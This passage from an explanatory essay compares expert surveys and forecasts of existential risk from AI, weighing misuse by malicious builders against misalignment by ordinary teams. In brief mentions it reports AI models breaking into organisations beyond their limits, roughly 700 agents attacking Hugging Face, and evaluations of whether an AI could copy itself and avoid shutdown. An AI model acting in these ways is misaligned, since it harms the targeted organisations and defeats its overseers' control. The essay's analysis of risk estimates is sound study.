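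Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, answered "zero" and called the idea ludicrous. He thought a very intelligent question-answering system would have no ambitions unless somebody set out to give it some, and as far as he knew nobody was doing so. Monica Anderson, who ran a small AI company, also put the risk at zero. She argued that every intelligence makes mistakes in a complicated world, so people could eventually unplug even a system designed to be unstoppable.

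Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, came closest to addressing the claim about ordinary teams. He rejected the question because he thought anyone who used a design with unstable motivations would fail to build anything intelligent enough to be dangerous. The models that broke into real organisations in 2026 are evidence against his view, since they were skilled at hacking and did not stay within their limits, though they may fall short of the general intelligence he had in mind.

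Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He considered AI the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Donald Loveland, a retired specialist in automated theorem proving, said 95%, but he meant that artificial minds would ultimately replace humans through a kind of evolution. He thought people were safe from an AI takeover this century.

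Only Laurent Orseau, who worked on the theory of AGI, brought up malice in a way that bears on the comparison. He doubted that anyone could build a provably friendly AI, partly because "there are bad guys who would love to use such a nice tool". He meant people who abuse a system rather than those who build it, and he didn't say how much of the danger came from them. He expected the overall risk of extinction to be fairly low if people took it seriously.

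Abram Demski, then a doctoral student, showed his arithmetic. He thought extinction was likely only if a human-level AI met five conditions, and he gave each a rough probability:

- It has long-term goals of its own (10 per cent).
- Nobody has socialised it (10 per cent).
- It finds spare computing power on the internet (90 per cent).
- Its goal implies human extinction (50 per cent).
- It has no equally capable rivals (10 per cent).

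The product is 0.045 per cent, which Demski raised to 0.1 per cent to allow for other scenarios. Raising each of the three 10 per cent figures to 30 per cent would multiply the product by 27, to about 1.2 per cent. Demski admitted that he might have found so many reasons for a low number because he was looking for them, which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about long chains of premises.

These interviews are useful because they record people's reasons, but they can't show what most researchers believed. Kruel had no fixed rule for choosing whom to ask. He wrote to well-known academics, people his readers suggested and people he found by searching the web. Many of them declined. One called speculation about AI a waste of time, and another's employer prohibited such interviews.

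### The surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a think tank in Berkeley, chose its sample systematically. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The mean was about 16 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. The survey asked about very bad outcomes in four ways. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave them at least a 10 per cent chance, according to DailyAI.

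One of the four versions is particularly relevant to ordinary teams because it asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. This excludes deliberate misuse, such as by a terrorist whose AI obeys him. The median answer was 10 per cent, which was higher than the median for the version about AI advances as a whole. That is inconsistent, since losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome. But different researchers answered the two versions, so they need not have contradicted themselves individually. Mentioning control may have made the danger easier to imagine.

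Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50 per cent chance that machines could fully take over every occupation by 2116. If a few words can double a probability or move a date by almost 70 years, a modest difference between answers about misuse and answers about misalignment would mean very little.

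AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. About 73 per cent of respondents thought that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Fewer thought the same about a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals weren't set correctly. This is some evidence that AI researchers worry more about malice than about accidents. But people can worry about a scenario without thinking it likely, and they may also worry about harms far smaller than a catastrophe. False information, including deepfakes, worried the most respondents (86 per cent).

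News coverage simplified the results. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported an average estimate of 5 per cent for human extinction, but the figure was a median and the question also covered disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the survey itself. Katja Grace, who leads the project, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust her methods were. She ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

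The most serious doubt concerns who chooses to answer. Only about 17 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2022 took part. Suppose half of all AI researchers were worried about extinction, and a quarter of the worried ones replied but only 9 per cent of the others did. The response rate would be 17 per cent, and worried people would make up about 74 per cent of the sample. (These two reply rates are invented. The bias could also be small, or run the other way.)

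### Forecasters and AI experts

In the summer of 2022, researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists in various dangers debated their estimates with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI expert gave 12 per cent. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38 and 3 per cent.

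The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4 per cent, and engineered pathogens less likely, at 0.8 per cent. These categories sort catastrophes by technology rather than by intent. A cult that used AI to design a virus could arguably belong under either AI or pathogens, and the AI category would include both a company that lost control of its model and a dictator who used one to kill. We therefore can't tell from the tournament which kind of actor the forecasters feared.

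Individual estimates differed far more than the group medians did. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of estimates for extinction by AI ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent. Background may explain part of the gap between the groups. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting connected with effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Those who attended may have learned something true about AI risk, or people already concerned about it may have been more likely to attend.

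In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why such people disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Neither group moved much towards the other during long discussions. Afterwards the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 20 per cent.

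The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time and the concerned group giving 40 per cent.

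Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, which would leave people time to respond. That supports the argument that people can correct a failure, but it doesn't mean the sceptics thought ordinary developers build safe systems.

### Estimates that separate misuse from misalignment

A few researchers have divided the risk by cause. According to AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence*, the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton thinks that only around half of the existential risk from AI comes from misalignment, and that misuse and other causes are important too. His estimate is about as close as any of these sources comes to comparing the risk from ordinary teams with the risk from malevolent builders. But a malevolent builder can also lose control of a misaligned system, so the share of risk from misalignment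 isn't the same as the share from ordinary teams. This is also one person's estimate, and AI Impacts warns that everyone it interviewed for the series was already concerned about AI and had an incentive to see the evidence for danger as strong.

*Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) reports estimates from 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The question isolates misalignment well, but the survey had no matching question about misuse. A commenter on the results was surprised that the figures were higher than most of about 15 earlier estimates.

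AI safety specialists disagree about whether misalignment is the main threat. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 of them. Many considered a takeover by misaligned AI the main threat, but the interviewer found more opposition to this view than expected. Others have long worried about who would control an obedient system. A commenter on the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* thought a machine serving only the most powerful 1 per cent of humanity was much more likely than a technical accident that destroyed civilisation.

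That worry seems to have become more common. In February 2026, 59 people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, answered questions about where their community should put its effort. About 73 per cent wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to take over, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI.

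The attendees were judging where extra effort would help most, so they did not necessarily consider misalignment the smaller danger. Someone might prioritise work on human takeover simply because fewer people were working on it. Several of the essays the organisers had circulated to attendees also made the case for that topic. A critic pointed out that the organisers had mostly invited people from one school of thought, so its favourite ideas were likely to do well.

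The table compares the medians.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 5% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | The same | 12% |
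| 11 sceptics, Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| 11 concerned participants, same exercise | The same | 20% |
| 44 people working on AI risk, 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% |
| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

None of the rows gives a figure for misuse alone. The outcomes also differ too much for an average to be meaningful. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* records that one alignment researcher at a major AI company gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 but an 85 per cent chance that it would permanently disempower humanity. Some of the summit attendees, by contrast, didn't count a loss of human control as disempowerment if human values continued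 to shape the future.

### Counting published risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, appears to offer a more objective comparison. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 published lists and classifies most of them by cause. It lists 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, while the sources left the intent of the rest unclear.

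This doesn't mean that malice and accident are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. The database includes risks ranging from plagiarism to pandemics, and each entry counts once. If one writer lists "fraud" and another divides it into five kinds of scam, the second adds five intentional risks to the total without making fraud more likely. Writers also borrow from earlier lists, so a familiar risk can appear many times. Slattery and colleagues say they couldn't record how likely or severe each risk was.

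"Intentional" also has an unusual meaning in the database, covering any harm that is an expected result of a person or an AI system pursuing a goal. If an AI agent deliberately broke into a company to finish a task, against its developers' wishes, the database could classify that risk as intentional. For the question of who causes catastrophes, however, it would be a good-faith failure by its developers.

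The counts show which risks writers have paid attention to. Only 7 per cent of the lists mentioned dangers from several AI systems interacting. About 700 OpenAI agents later attacked Hugging Face as a group, so a risk that few writers mention can still be serious.

### How reliable the estimates are

People have little practice estimating very small probabilities. One of Kruel's interviewees put the chance of extinction from one kind of badly designed AI below 10⁻²⁰. To justify that confidence, he would have to be able to make 100 billion billion equally confident judgements and expect to be wrong at most once. Small differences near zero also matter more than they seem. If an existential catastrophe killed all eight billion people, even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent would mean almost 10 million expected deaths.

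Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the sceptics were right. They gave that outcome a 99.88 per cent chance, and the concerned group gave it 80 per cent. Someone who had considered the two views equally credible should then favour the sceptics by about 5 to 4.

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and some have been wrong in each direction. In Kruel's series, Loosemore gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would be roughly as good as humans at science and engineering by 2025, which was too optimistic. John Tromp, a computer scientist who studies board games, expected computers to master only well-defined, specialised tasks in his lifetime. He had won a $1,000 bet in 2010 by beating a program at Go, but a stronger program beat him just over a year later.

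When more recent forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by a date 13 years earlier than in its 2022 survey.

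These mistakes are a reason to distrust low estimates that depend on slow progress, including part of the sceptics' case. They are much weaker evidence about whether good-faith failure or malice is the greater danger, because when progress is faster, ordinary teams have more powerful systems and, soon afterwards, so do the people who steal or abuse them.
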